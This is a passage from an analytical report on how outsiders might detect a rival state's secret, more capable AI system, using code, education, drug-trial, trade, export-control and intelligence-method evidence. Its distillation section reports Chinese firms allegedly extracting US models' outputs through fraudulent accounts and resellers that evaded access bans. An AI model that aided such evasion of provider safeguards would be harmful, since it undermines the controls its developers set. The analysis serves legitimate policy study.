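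They then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, 24 per cent in Germany, 23 in France, 22 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. *Science* published a revised version in 2026. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that the revision put the American share at 29 per cent and the resulting rise in programmers' output at 3.6 per cent, up from 2.4 in the first version.

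China therefore comes near the top for papers and last for code. The code figure was probably low because American companies and the Chinese government both restricted access to the best models, and because many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub. The data also end just before DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, so the 12 per cent is almost certainly out of date. Both figures reflect who had access to public models and a reason to use them on documents that outsiders can read, rather than how good Chinese AI is. A secret laboratory's code would not be on GitHub.

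### Questions that programmers no longer ask

AI use can also show in what people stop doing. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. But weekly posts had already fallen from 110,000 in 2016, so some of the drop would have happened anyway.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent called Segmentfault, because ChatGPT was not officially available in either country. They subtracted the change on those sites from the change on Stack Overflow, and allowed for each site's own earlier trend.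 The estimated effect was −0.17 on a roughly logarithmic scale, or a fall of 1 − e⁻⁰·¹⁷, about 16 per cent. By the end of April 2023 it had grown to about 25 per cent. Some Russian and Chinese programmers did get round the restrictions, which would make the true effect slightly larger.

The comparison also bears on hidden AI, although nobody designed it for that. If Chinese programmers had widely used a secret equivalent of ChatGPT in early 2023, questions on Segmentfault should have fallen as they did on Stack Overflow. They did not, which is modest evidence against wide use of such a system but not against a model that only a few hundred people could use. The same test would not work now, because programmers in China have good public Chinese models that could explain any fall.

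New questions on Stack Overflow have since almost stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1.34 million new questions for 2022, about 109,000 for 2025 and 1,442 for July 2026. AI is not the only cause. Newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderators, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) argues that AI sped up a decline that had other origins. However, PPC Land notes that the site still received over 1.3 million questions a year during those complaints. The counts can also change slightly because the public database omits deleted questions.

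The kinds of questions that disappear may be a more useful signal than how many do. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which AI companies had plenty of training data.

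Programmers first turned to public AI instead of online forums for the easiest and best-documented questions. With a much stronger system, they should also stop posting hard questions on obscure topics. If that happened in one country while programmers elsewhere kept posting such questions, it would be a more specific sign of a hidden system than a general decline. But so few people now post questions that a country's monthly total for a hard topic could be zero by chance.

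### What would change first in schools

In schools, AI affects homework first. The best evidence is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months. AI raised their homework marks by 18 per cent and cut the time they spent on homework by 30 per cent. Within six months, it also lowered their marks in monthly closed-book exams by 20 per cent. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 per cent for senior school and 24 per cent for university, but the full effect took about two years to appear.

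The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes how researchers compared the change in each pupil's marks with the change among pupils who hadn't started using AI yet. They could do this because pupils in one county started at different times. Reported use rose from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, with a big jump around DeepSeek's releases of September 2024 and January 2025. The main weakness is that pupils chose when to start and reported the date themselves. If some turned to AI because they were already falling behind, the estimated effect of AI would include some decline that would have happened anyway.

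Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users did equally well in exams and got better homework marks. In a randomised experiment by Reyes, an economist at Middlebury College, students who had used AI still had their learning gains a week later. The same public model could therefore raise or lower a country's exam results, depending on whether pupils use it to understand the work or to avoid it.

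Exam results are an awkward indicator of a rival's AI capability. In principle, a much better AI tutor should raise marks while shortening homework, but the Chinese pupils who finished fastest did worse in exams. If marks rose sharply in a few schools where pupils were also studying less, outsiders might suspect an unusual tutor, but they would first have to rule out selective admissions, easier papers and teaching to the test, which are all more common than a secret AI. They might also have to wait two years for entrance exams to show the full effect.

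Spending on private tutors might change sooner, because parents can cancel lessons at any time. This is hard to observe in China, where the government banned most for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in 2021 and tutors who carried on have reason not to advertise their prices. Teachers' working hours could also fall quickly if AI took over marking, but few school systems publish them more than once a year.

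Much of what is happening in Chinese schools is official policy. People's Daily's *China launches AI empowering education action plan* describes an April 2026 plan to use AI for marking, tutoring and reducing teachers' workload, and to make AI a foundation course at universities. On 30 November, the education ministry published 12 indicators of AI literacy for schoolchildren, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). If Chinese teachers spent less time on marking in 2027, the publicly announced plan would be an obvious explanation.

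UA.News' *China plans to introduce AI literacy for schoolchildren by 2030*, which summarises a Japan Times report, reports that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities require schools to have AI plans, and that Yunnan province intends to record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. Commitments in more than 100 public purchasing documents totalled at least $31 million over a year, or about 16 cents for each of China's nearly 200 million schoolchildren, although the documents surely cover only part of the spending. One rural school short of qualified teachers uses tablets running Alibaba's Qwen models and products from ByteDance and Z.ai, all of which outsiders can study.

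Homework times, exam marks and school purchases are good evidence of how widely a country uses known AI, but they are close to useless for finding a model that its owner wants to hide. A system that taught millions of children would not stay secret for long, since any pupil could show it to a journalist. The owner could run a small trial in a few closed schools, but outsiders would probably learn of it from a parent before they saw it in these data.

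### Why American students are leaving computing

Students' course choices look like a better early sign, because people choose courses with the next decade in mind. The number of undergraduates studying computer science in the United States fell by 12.4 per cent in the year to autumn 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). Total undergraduate numbers rose slightly, and engineering and health courses each grew by more than 6 per cent. The figures are preliminary and cover 46 per cent of the institutions that report to the National Student Clearinghouse.

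Many reports blamed AI for the fall in US computer science enrolment, but there are at least two other possible causes, a shortage of foreign students and a weak job market for programmers. Rembert (2026), in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, notes that the preliminary data do not separate out foreign students, and that college applications from abroad fell by about 10 per cent in 2026.

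Changes in foreign enrolment can't explain much of the decline in undergraduate computing, at least up to spring 2026. National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026) shows that undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year colleges was already down 8.4 per cent that spring, while the number of foreign undergraduates in all subjects was up 3.9 per cent. Computing enrolment fell by 11.2 per cent at two-year colleges, which have relatively few foreign students.

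Changes in foreign enrolment matter more for graduate courses than for undergraduate ones. KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) reports that American universities lost about 10,000 foreign graduate students in the autumn of 2025, after the government disrupted visas and cancelled research funding. Rembert reports that computing enrolment fell over two years by 18.4 per cent among undergraduates and 27.1 per cent among graduates. Dividing out the 2026 falls gives the decline in the other year, which shows when each group's enrolment fell.

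| Computing students | Change in 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | about −7% | −12% |
| Graduate | about −19% | about −10% |

Graduate courses lost the most students in the year of the visa problems, and undergraduate courses lost more the year after. That pattern fits visas as a main cause of the first drop and worries about jobs as a main cause of the second.

The effect of AI is harder to separate from that of the job market. In 2024, when AI coding tools were much weaker than they are now, unemployment among recent computer science graduates was already 7 per cent, about three points above the overall rate. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were laying them off. By 2026 AI was doing much of the work that junior programmers used to do, so it probably contributed both to the shortage of jobs and to students' fear of one. Matthew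 Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's research director, told KIOS that students read the same news about layoffs and AI as everyone else.

His remark also explains why course choice would not reveal a hidden model. Students react to what they have heard, and they can't have heard about a model that is kept secret. Even with ChatGPT, which was widely known from its first week, the American decline came three years later.

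Some governments decide how many places universities offer, and they also know about their own secret AI systems. China's action plan includes adjusting university subjects to suit new industries. If officials abruptly closed courses for a profession whose work public AI still did badly, they might know about a more capable system that had not been made public. Observers would have to check whether falling birth rates, budget cuts or a wish to train more engineers explained the closures. A government cautious about revealing its AI capability would leave the courses open for another year.

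### From discovery to patient

Medicine involves a longer series of steps than education, and outsiders can observe several of them. Scientists first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. A company patents the molecule, tests it on animals and registers trials in people. If the trials succeed, a regulator approves the drug, doctors prescribe it, and patients' health may eventually improve enough to show in the statistics.

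| Step | Usual time it takes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a drug candidate | 3 to 5 years | Patent applications, 18 months after filing |
| Safety tests in animals | about 1 year | Little until a trial begins |
| Three phases of trials in people | 6 to 9 years | Registrations at the start, results at the end |
| Regulator's review | about 1 year | Approval |
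| Prescribing | months to years | Sales and prescription records |
| Effects on patients' health | years | Survival and hospital statistics |

So far, AI has shortened the first step the most. The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. In a mid-stage trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short.

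The later steps have not shortened in the same way. Insilico chose rentosertib as a candidate in early 2021. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the final, Phase 3 trial had received the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients for a year each. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, so the drug may go on sale in 2029 or 2030, about ten years after the AI found the target.

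A stronger AI could speed up more of drug development, for example by choosing patients better or predicting which molecules will be toxic. But a trial that measures how patients are doing after a year would still take at least a year. Patents and trial registrations would therefore be among the first signs of a breakthrough in drug discovery, and approvals, prescriptions and survival rates among the last.

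A secret project that started looking for targets in January 2027 and worked as fast as Insilico did would have a candidate in the middle of 2028. It could register a first trial in the middle of 2029, after a year of animal tests. If it applied for patents in January 2028, the applications would become public in July 2029. Either way, outsiders would wait about two and a half years for a public sign of the project. The owner could lengthen the wait by filing later, although a competitor might then patent the molecule first.

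Hospitals could use a hidden AI directly to diagnose patients and choose treatments, which could change prescriptions within weeks. A sudden shift towards an unusual but successful treatment in one hospital network might therefore be a sign of such an AI. But the doctors involved would know where the advice came from, and new guidelines or drug marketing can change prescribing just as fast.

### China's new drugs as a test of attribution

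China's drug industry has grown so quickly that an outsider might suspect secret help. Tang, Yuan and colleagues report in *Impact of China’s Drug Regulatory Reforms on the Development of Anti-Tumor Drugs* (2026) that the country approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025. That year, Chinese companies signed deals totaling more than $130 billion to license drugs to others, though such totals usually include payments that depend on later success.

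The timing of the 2025 drug approvals rules out most of the case for hidden AI. At normal development speeds, scientists began work on these drugs between about 2009 and 2014, long before modern language models. Even at Insilico's pace, a drug discovered with AI in 2020 would not have been ready for approval in 2025. The approvals would have looked much the same with or without a secret system, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

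The growth also began before ChatGPT existed. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* finds that the number of first-stage trials grew by an average of 37 per cent a year from 2011 to 2020, which compounds to a 17-fold increase over nine years.

Regulatory reform is the strongest explanation. In September 2015 Chinese regulators had a backlog of 22,000 applications to test or sell drugs. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* reports that regulators hired more reviewers, simplified the procedures and cleared the backlog by the end of 2017, leaving about 4,500 applications outstanding at any time. Clearing 17,500 old applications in just over two years would by itself look like a surge of invention. Regulators also promised to decide on trial applications within 60 days, and *China's reform of the regulatory system for medical products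 and its impact* (Song, Sang and colleagues, 2019) records that China joined the international body for drug standards in 2017.

*Balancing medical innovation and affordability in the new healthcare ecosystem in China* calls the reform the most important driver of new drugs. Tang and colleagues also give it much of the credit, but they work for the regulator and have an interest in doing so. *Evolution of Early-Phase Anticancer Drug Investigations in China* links the reform to more and faster cancer trials, but timing alone can't separate the reform's effect from that of other changes in the same years.

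The state has also funded drug development through a national programme since 2008, which fits the growth before 2015 better than the reform does. Scientists trained in America and Europe came home to start companies, though their number is hard to establish. A People's Daily headline reported 530,000 students returning in 2025, but that figure covers every subject. China's population of 1.4 billion also makes it easier to find patients for trials. Together these causes explain the rise up to about 2022 without AI.

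AI may well have contributed since then, but much of its contribution is public. Insilico is listed in Hong Kong, runs its trial in Chinese hospitals and advertises its use of AI. To find contributions that aren't public, an analyst would have to compare new trial registrations with a trend that was already steep. If registrations would have grown by 37 per cent anyway, a doubling in one year would put them only 46 per cent above the trend, and a change in the rules could easily cause that.

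A shift towards more original drugs would not prove hidden AI capability either, because the cancer-trial study finds that Chinese companies were already moving from copies of existing drugs to new targets under the reform. A short interval between target and candidate was remarkable when Insilico achieved it, but any well-funded company can now try to do the same with commercial software.

An unusually high success rate in drug trials would be harder to explain without advanced AI. Roughly three in ten drugs that enter Phase 2, the first real test of whether they work, go on to the next phase. At that rate, an organisation testing ten drugs with new targets would have about a 1 in 630 chance of eight or more succeeding. Several hundred companies run such trials, so one of them might do this by chance, and a cautious company can improve its rate by testing only ideas that already seem likely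 to work. Caution is a less plausible explanation if the drugs have new targets in unrelated diseases, and foreign companies that want to license them would examine the data closely.

An unusual run of Phase 2 successes is probably the strongest sign in education and health that a rival has a secret, more capable AI system. More patents, more trials and faster drug design mostly show that a country is making good use of AI that everyone has. But a run of successes would take years to appear. Phase 2 results for Insilico's drug rentosertib came out in 2025, about six years after the company began searching for a target, and an observer would need a series of such results from the same organisation.

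## Early signs in trade

When a drug does well in trials, its owner can license it to a foreign company years before patients can buy it, and the payment appears in trade statistics. Foreign customers also keep their own purchase records, which a rival government can't alter. But trade statistics cover what a country sells, and the owner of a hidden AI is unlikely to sell the AI itself.

### What to look for in the figures

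A country with much better AI than its competitors could undercut foreign software and services, export things it had never exported before, replace its products more often, and buy less expertise from abroad.

| Effect | Where it would show | How often figures appear | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper software and services | Companies' price lists; import price indexes | Daily for lists, monthly for indexes | Subsidy, a weaker currency, weak demand at home |
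| New export lines | Customs records by product; service exports by type | Monthly | Subsidy, foreign investment, factories moving between countries |
| Faster product cycles | Launch dates; average price within a customs category | Continuously for launches, monthly for customs data | More engineers, tougher competition, minor redesigns |
| Less imported expertise | Payments for foreign patents, software and technical services | Monthly in total, yearly in detail by country | Sanctions, buy-domestic rules, tax planning |

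Prices are the easiest sign to follow, because anyone can look up what an AI company charges. Official indexes are less useful, since the American import price index covers goods and a few transport services but not software. A low price can also have many ordinary causes. If the yuan loses 5 per cent against the dollar, a Chinese exporter can cut its dollar price by almost 5 per cent and still receive the same number of yuan. Companies that can't sell enough at home often sell cheaply abroad, and Chinese factory prices fell for more than three years from October 2022.

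New products can be hard to find in customs data. Governments revise the international list of product categories only about every five years, and the next revision is due in 2028. Until the list is revised, customs agencies may record a new kind of machine under an old category, sometimes for years.

Large trade totals mostly reflect the public AI boom. China's exports in September 2026 were more than 36 per cent higher than a year earlier, and The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) links much of the strength to AI products. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reports that trade in AI-related goods rose 52.4 per cent in the first five months of the year. But that figure combines imports and exports, and it covers goods such as computer parts and optical cables, which the whole world is buying for data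 centres, so China would be selling more of them even without a secret model.

A fall in imports can mislead too. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will drop from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Washington restricts sales of AI chips to China, and Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. Either policy would have cut the foreign share even if Chinese chips had not improved, so the drop does not by itself show that China no longer needs foreign designs.

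### Two records of one sale

A government that left a new export out of its own statistics would still have its customers' records to worry about. If the exporter records a value *X* and the importer records *M*, the unexplained gap is

*M* − *X*(1 + *f*),

where *f* allows for freight and insurance, which importers usually include and exporters do not. If a country reports exports of $100 million, its partner reports imports of $130 million, and *f* is 6 per cent, then $24 million needs an explanation.

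Tax often explains why two countries' records of the same trade differ. In 2004 the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of the same imports. The gap grew by about 3 per cent for each extra percentage point of tax on a product. Importers were evidently understating values or describing goods as something cheaper. For the servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia, export controls gave sellers another reason to hide the trade.

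Services are much harder to compare because they don't pass through customs. Statisticians rely mainly on company surveys and bank records, and they can disagree even about which country sells more to the other. For years, the United States and the United Kingdom have each reported selling more services to the other than they buy. This is partly because American statisticians count Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man with the United Kingdom, and British statisticians don't.

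AI services make this worse. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). When an American customer pays Amazon, the purchase is domestic, and only Z.ai's share, if any, crosses a border. A Chinese company could also bill its customers from Singapore. When somebody downloads an open-weight model for free, neither country has a sale to record.

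### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models, the most important Chinese AI export of 2026, barely appear in trade statistics. In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the findings of a seven-month investigation. They found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

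Part of the evidence came from three companies that use Chinese AI models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Beijing company Moonshot. A sale of Cursor to a German customer counts as an American export.

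The chairs concluded that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the best available figures, which come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American use of OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

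According to the investigation, such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run a model on their own machines. They could also overstate the Chinese share of the market, because people who use OpenRouter are shopping around between models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample is unrepresentative, as the tyres from crashed German aircraft were, but in this case nobody knows how to correct for the bias.

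Tokens also give a very different picture from money. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If the whole 60 per cent went to Chinese models at a thirtieth of the price of the rest, those models would receive

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30) = 4.8 per cent

of the spending. A country could supply most of the AI work in a market and earn so little that an analyst of trade values would hardly notice.

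These figures are good evidence that Chinese public models are useful, which anyone can establish by testing them, but whether China has something better is a separate question. The committee chairs see free release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) links open models to a plan for gathering data from Chinese factories that use them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives a simpler commercial explanation, that companies trailing the leaders give away their weights to win trust and users. Any of these reasons could lead a country to release models freely, whether or not it had a stronger one in secret.

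One release counts slightly against hoarding. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A secretive state would most want to keep this kind of capability to itself, yet Z.ai let anyone download the model. However, the state might have allowed the release because it had something stronger.

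### Learning from a rival's answers

An exported model may also owe much of its ability to somebody else. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. If the student gives probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to the teacher's answer *y* to a question *x*, training adjusts its weights to reduce

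−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

averaged over all the answers. Raising the probability of an answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent lowers this number from 4.6 to 0.7. The student can learn from worked solutions that it could not have found by itself, and its developer avoids much of the cost of finding them. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model against its terms of use.

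The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of their strategy. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around a ban on Chinese customers.

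*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, compiles Anthropic's figures on Chinese companies' use of Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges, made through about 49,000 such accounts, to four companies. Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

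That is strong evidence of large-scale copying, but it doesn't show how much the copying contributed. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 90 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 160 times as many. Distilled answers matter most in the later stages of training, which use far less data. DeepSeek's R1 had about 800,000 examples in one such stage, so even 150,000 exchanges could have made a difference. But DeepSeek's models have been among China's best, even though Anthropic attributed almost 200 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek.

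The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1, but accepts that the web pages it trained on probably contained text by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore distil a rival's model to some extent without intending to.

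Distillation affects the other traces too. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies believe it reduces the computing power, electricity and basic research a developer needs. If so, an analyst who estimated a laboratory's capability from its chips would guess too low. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading, was calculated by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded whatever an American company had spent on a teacher model.

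### What a good or cheap model shows

A strong exported model is weaker evidence of home-grown ability when copying could plausibly explain its strength. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, but says benchmark scores alone cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. The timing of new skills may help. If a Chinese model acquires a skill a few months after an American model first offers it, copying is a good explanation. If the Chinese model has the skill first, there was no public American model to copy it from. American companies could also block the copiers and see whether their progress slows, although new chip restrictions would make the result harder to interpret.

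Copying on this scale is some evidence against a hidden capability, because a company with a much better model in-house would have less need for Claude's answers. As an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of Chinese laboratories without such a model would copy this heavily, but only 20 per cent of those with one would. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, which lowers the probability of a hidden capability from a base rate of 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. A laboratory with a better model might still copy particular skills. The evidence also covers only the companies caught copying, so it would be of little use in judging a separate government laboratory.

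Low prices have at least three explanations, which are efficiency, subsidy and something better that the owner has held back. The price of a model is

price = cost + profit − subsidy,

so nobody can work out the cost from the price alone. Suppose an American company charges $30 for work that costs it $10, while a Chinese company charges $1 for work that costs it $2. The price differs by a factor of 30 and the cost by a factor of only five.

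There is evidence of both efficiency and subsidy among Chinese AI developers. A House China committee report quoted in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as focusing on models that need little computing power. According to the November investigation, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* also describes an industry struggling to make profits.

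When a model's weights are open, outsiders can partly tell whether its low price comes from low running costs or from subsidy. An American cloud company can run the same model on its own chips without any Chinese subsidy. If it can charge about as little as the developer and still make money, the model is cheap to run. This doesn't reveal what the model cost to develop, and state support or copying may have helped most at that stage.

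It is harder to test whether the owner is hiding a more capable model, because a small, cheap and surprisingly good public model could have been distilled from either that hidden model or Claude. The two cases would look different only if the small model could do things it could not have learned from any public model. There is no clear example of this among Chinese exports in 2026.

### What Beijing wants to guard

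Governments sometimes reveal which technologies they value by restricting their export. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the order, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. An observer could have inferred from the order alone that American officials thought the models were unusually powerful.

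China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and 23 of them concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. A ban would cover models trained on the state's most sensitive data, AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure, and certain tools for writing malicious code. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

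- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

Licences would also apply to some chip designs and to methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations barely changes the probability that a secret Chinese model exists, because officials would probably have picked that number either way. No released Chinese model is known to have reached it. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Officials might have chosen the number because they know of a secret model above it, but a 2023 American executive order and a Californian law use the same number, and the Chinese ministry said it had consulted international practice. A rule meant to last for several years also has to allow for bigger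 models. The rule's condition of more than 2 trillion parameters can be explained without a secret model, since four public Chinese models already meet it.

The draft is better evidence of what Beijing considers worth protecting. ChinaTalk connects one of its registration rules to Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and it would let foreigners keep using restricted models over the internet. Beijing seems content for foreigners to use Chinese AI but wants more control over who holds the technology behind it. Any well-informed outsider would have named most of the listed technologies. A sudden restriction on an obscure technique that foreigners thought worthless would be a much better clue to a hidden capability.

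The other reading is that China wants something to bargain with. Its restrictions on rare earths in 2025 caused shortages at American carmakers within weeks and helped bring President Trump to negotiate. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that officials have since been looking for other products that foreigners would miss, and the same week's announcements covered solar equipment, tunnelling machines and parts for dredgers. China set a precedent in AI in 2020, when it added algorithms to its list of restricted exports after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Washington uses controls in a similar way. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary secured a new rule on Chinese access to American chips hours before leaving for talks in China.

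Bargaining explains the timing and the odd mixture of products better than a secret model does. It explains the exemptions less well, since a government that wanted to frighten foreign customers would not promise automatic licences for open-source releases. Chinese officials call the revision routine, but ChinaTalk finds no earlier case in which they required companies to register exports while a list was still a draft, so their explanation is hard to accept in full. Bargaining and routine revision are probably both at work, and neither requires a hidden capability.

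So far, the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

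If the draft rules take effect, a Chinese laboratory's decision to stop publishing the weights of its best models will become a weaker possible sign of a hidden capability. A laboratory that stopped in 2027 might be hiding a breakthrough, but it might only be waiting for a licence. Observers would learn more from whether it still sold foreigners access to those models over the internet, which the draft generally allows.

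## How intelligence services combine signals, and how they go wrong

An intelligence service would usually have several kinds of evidence about a rival's AI. A customs official might notice odd server imports, an image analyst might spot a new substation, and a case officer might meet an engineer who wants to talk. The service would then have to decide whether these had a common cause. Services have worked on such problems for decades, mostly when assessing armies and nuclear programmes. Their methods are sensible, but they have still made large mistakes, both overestimating and underestimating their rivals.

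### Lists of warning indicators

A warning indicator is something a rival would probably do before an event that an intelligence service wants to foresee. Analysts work backwards from the event to the preparations it needs. For each preparation, they identify a sign that a particular source can observe, establish how often it occurs in normal times, and decide how big a change should trigger a report. They check the whole list at fixed intervals and record which signs have not appeared as well as which have. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to pick out only the signs that fit a favourite theory after the fact.

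The method suits events with familiar preparations. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes a bill that would create a task force to coordinate warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and analysts know that an invasion needs ships, fuel and troops near the coast. A hidden AI breakthrough has no standard sequence of preparations. The best place to start is probably a large training run, which, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. Daley treats computing power as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability, because models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. A list of AI warning signs could also include an unexplained shortage of chips in the rival's home market, the disappearance of one research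 topic, and a sudden end to a laboratory's copying of foreign models.

The KGB's Operation RYAN shows how a list of warning signs can go wrong. From 1981 Moscow told its officers abroad to look for preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Officers in London were to count lit windows at the defence ministry at night and check whether the price paid to blood donors had risen, although British donors were unpaid. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, his colleagues reported alarming observations they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

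### A table for a suspected project

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the important evidence, then takes each item of evidence in turn and checks how well it fits each explanation. An item that fits all of them equally well doesn't help choose between them. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence seems to support the others. Finally, the analyst checks which items the result depends on and notes what future observations would change it.

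The table below applies the method to a hypothetical laboratory with four possible explanations for its behaviour. The third explanation, that the laboratory's progress comes from copying, is close to what the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) believes about much of Chinese AI.

| Evidence | Hidden stronger model | Ordinary secret work | Copying foreign models | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
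| Researchers stop publishing on one topic | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A new site draws 130 MW | Fits | Fits | Against | Against |
| The laboratory still copies American models heavily | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One insider says an internal model is a year ahead | Fits | Against | Against | Fits |
| Items against | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

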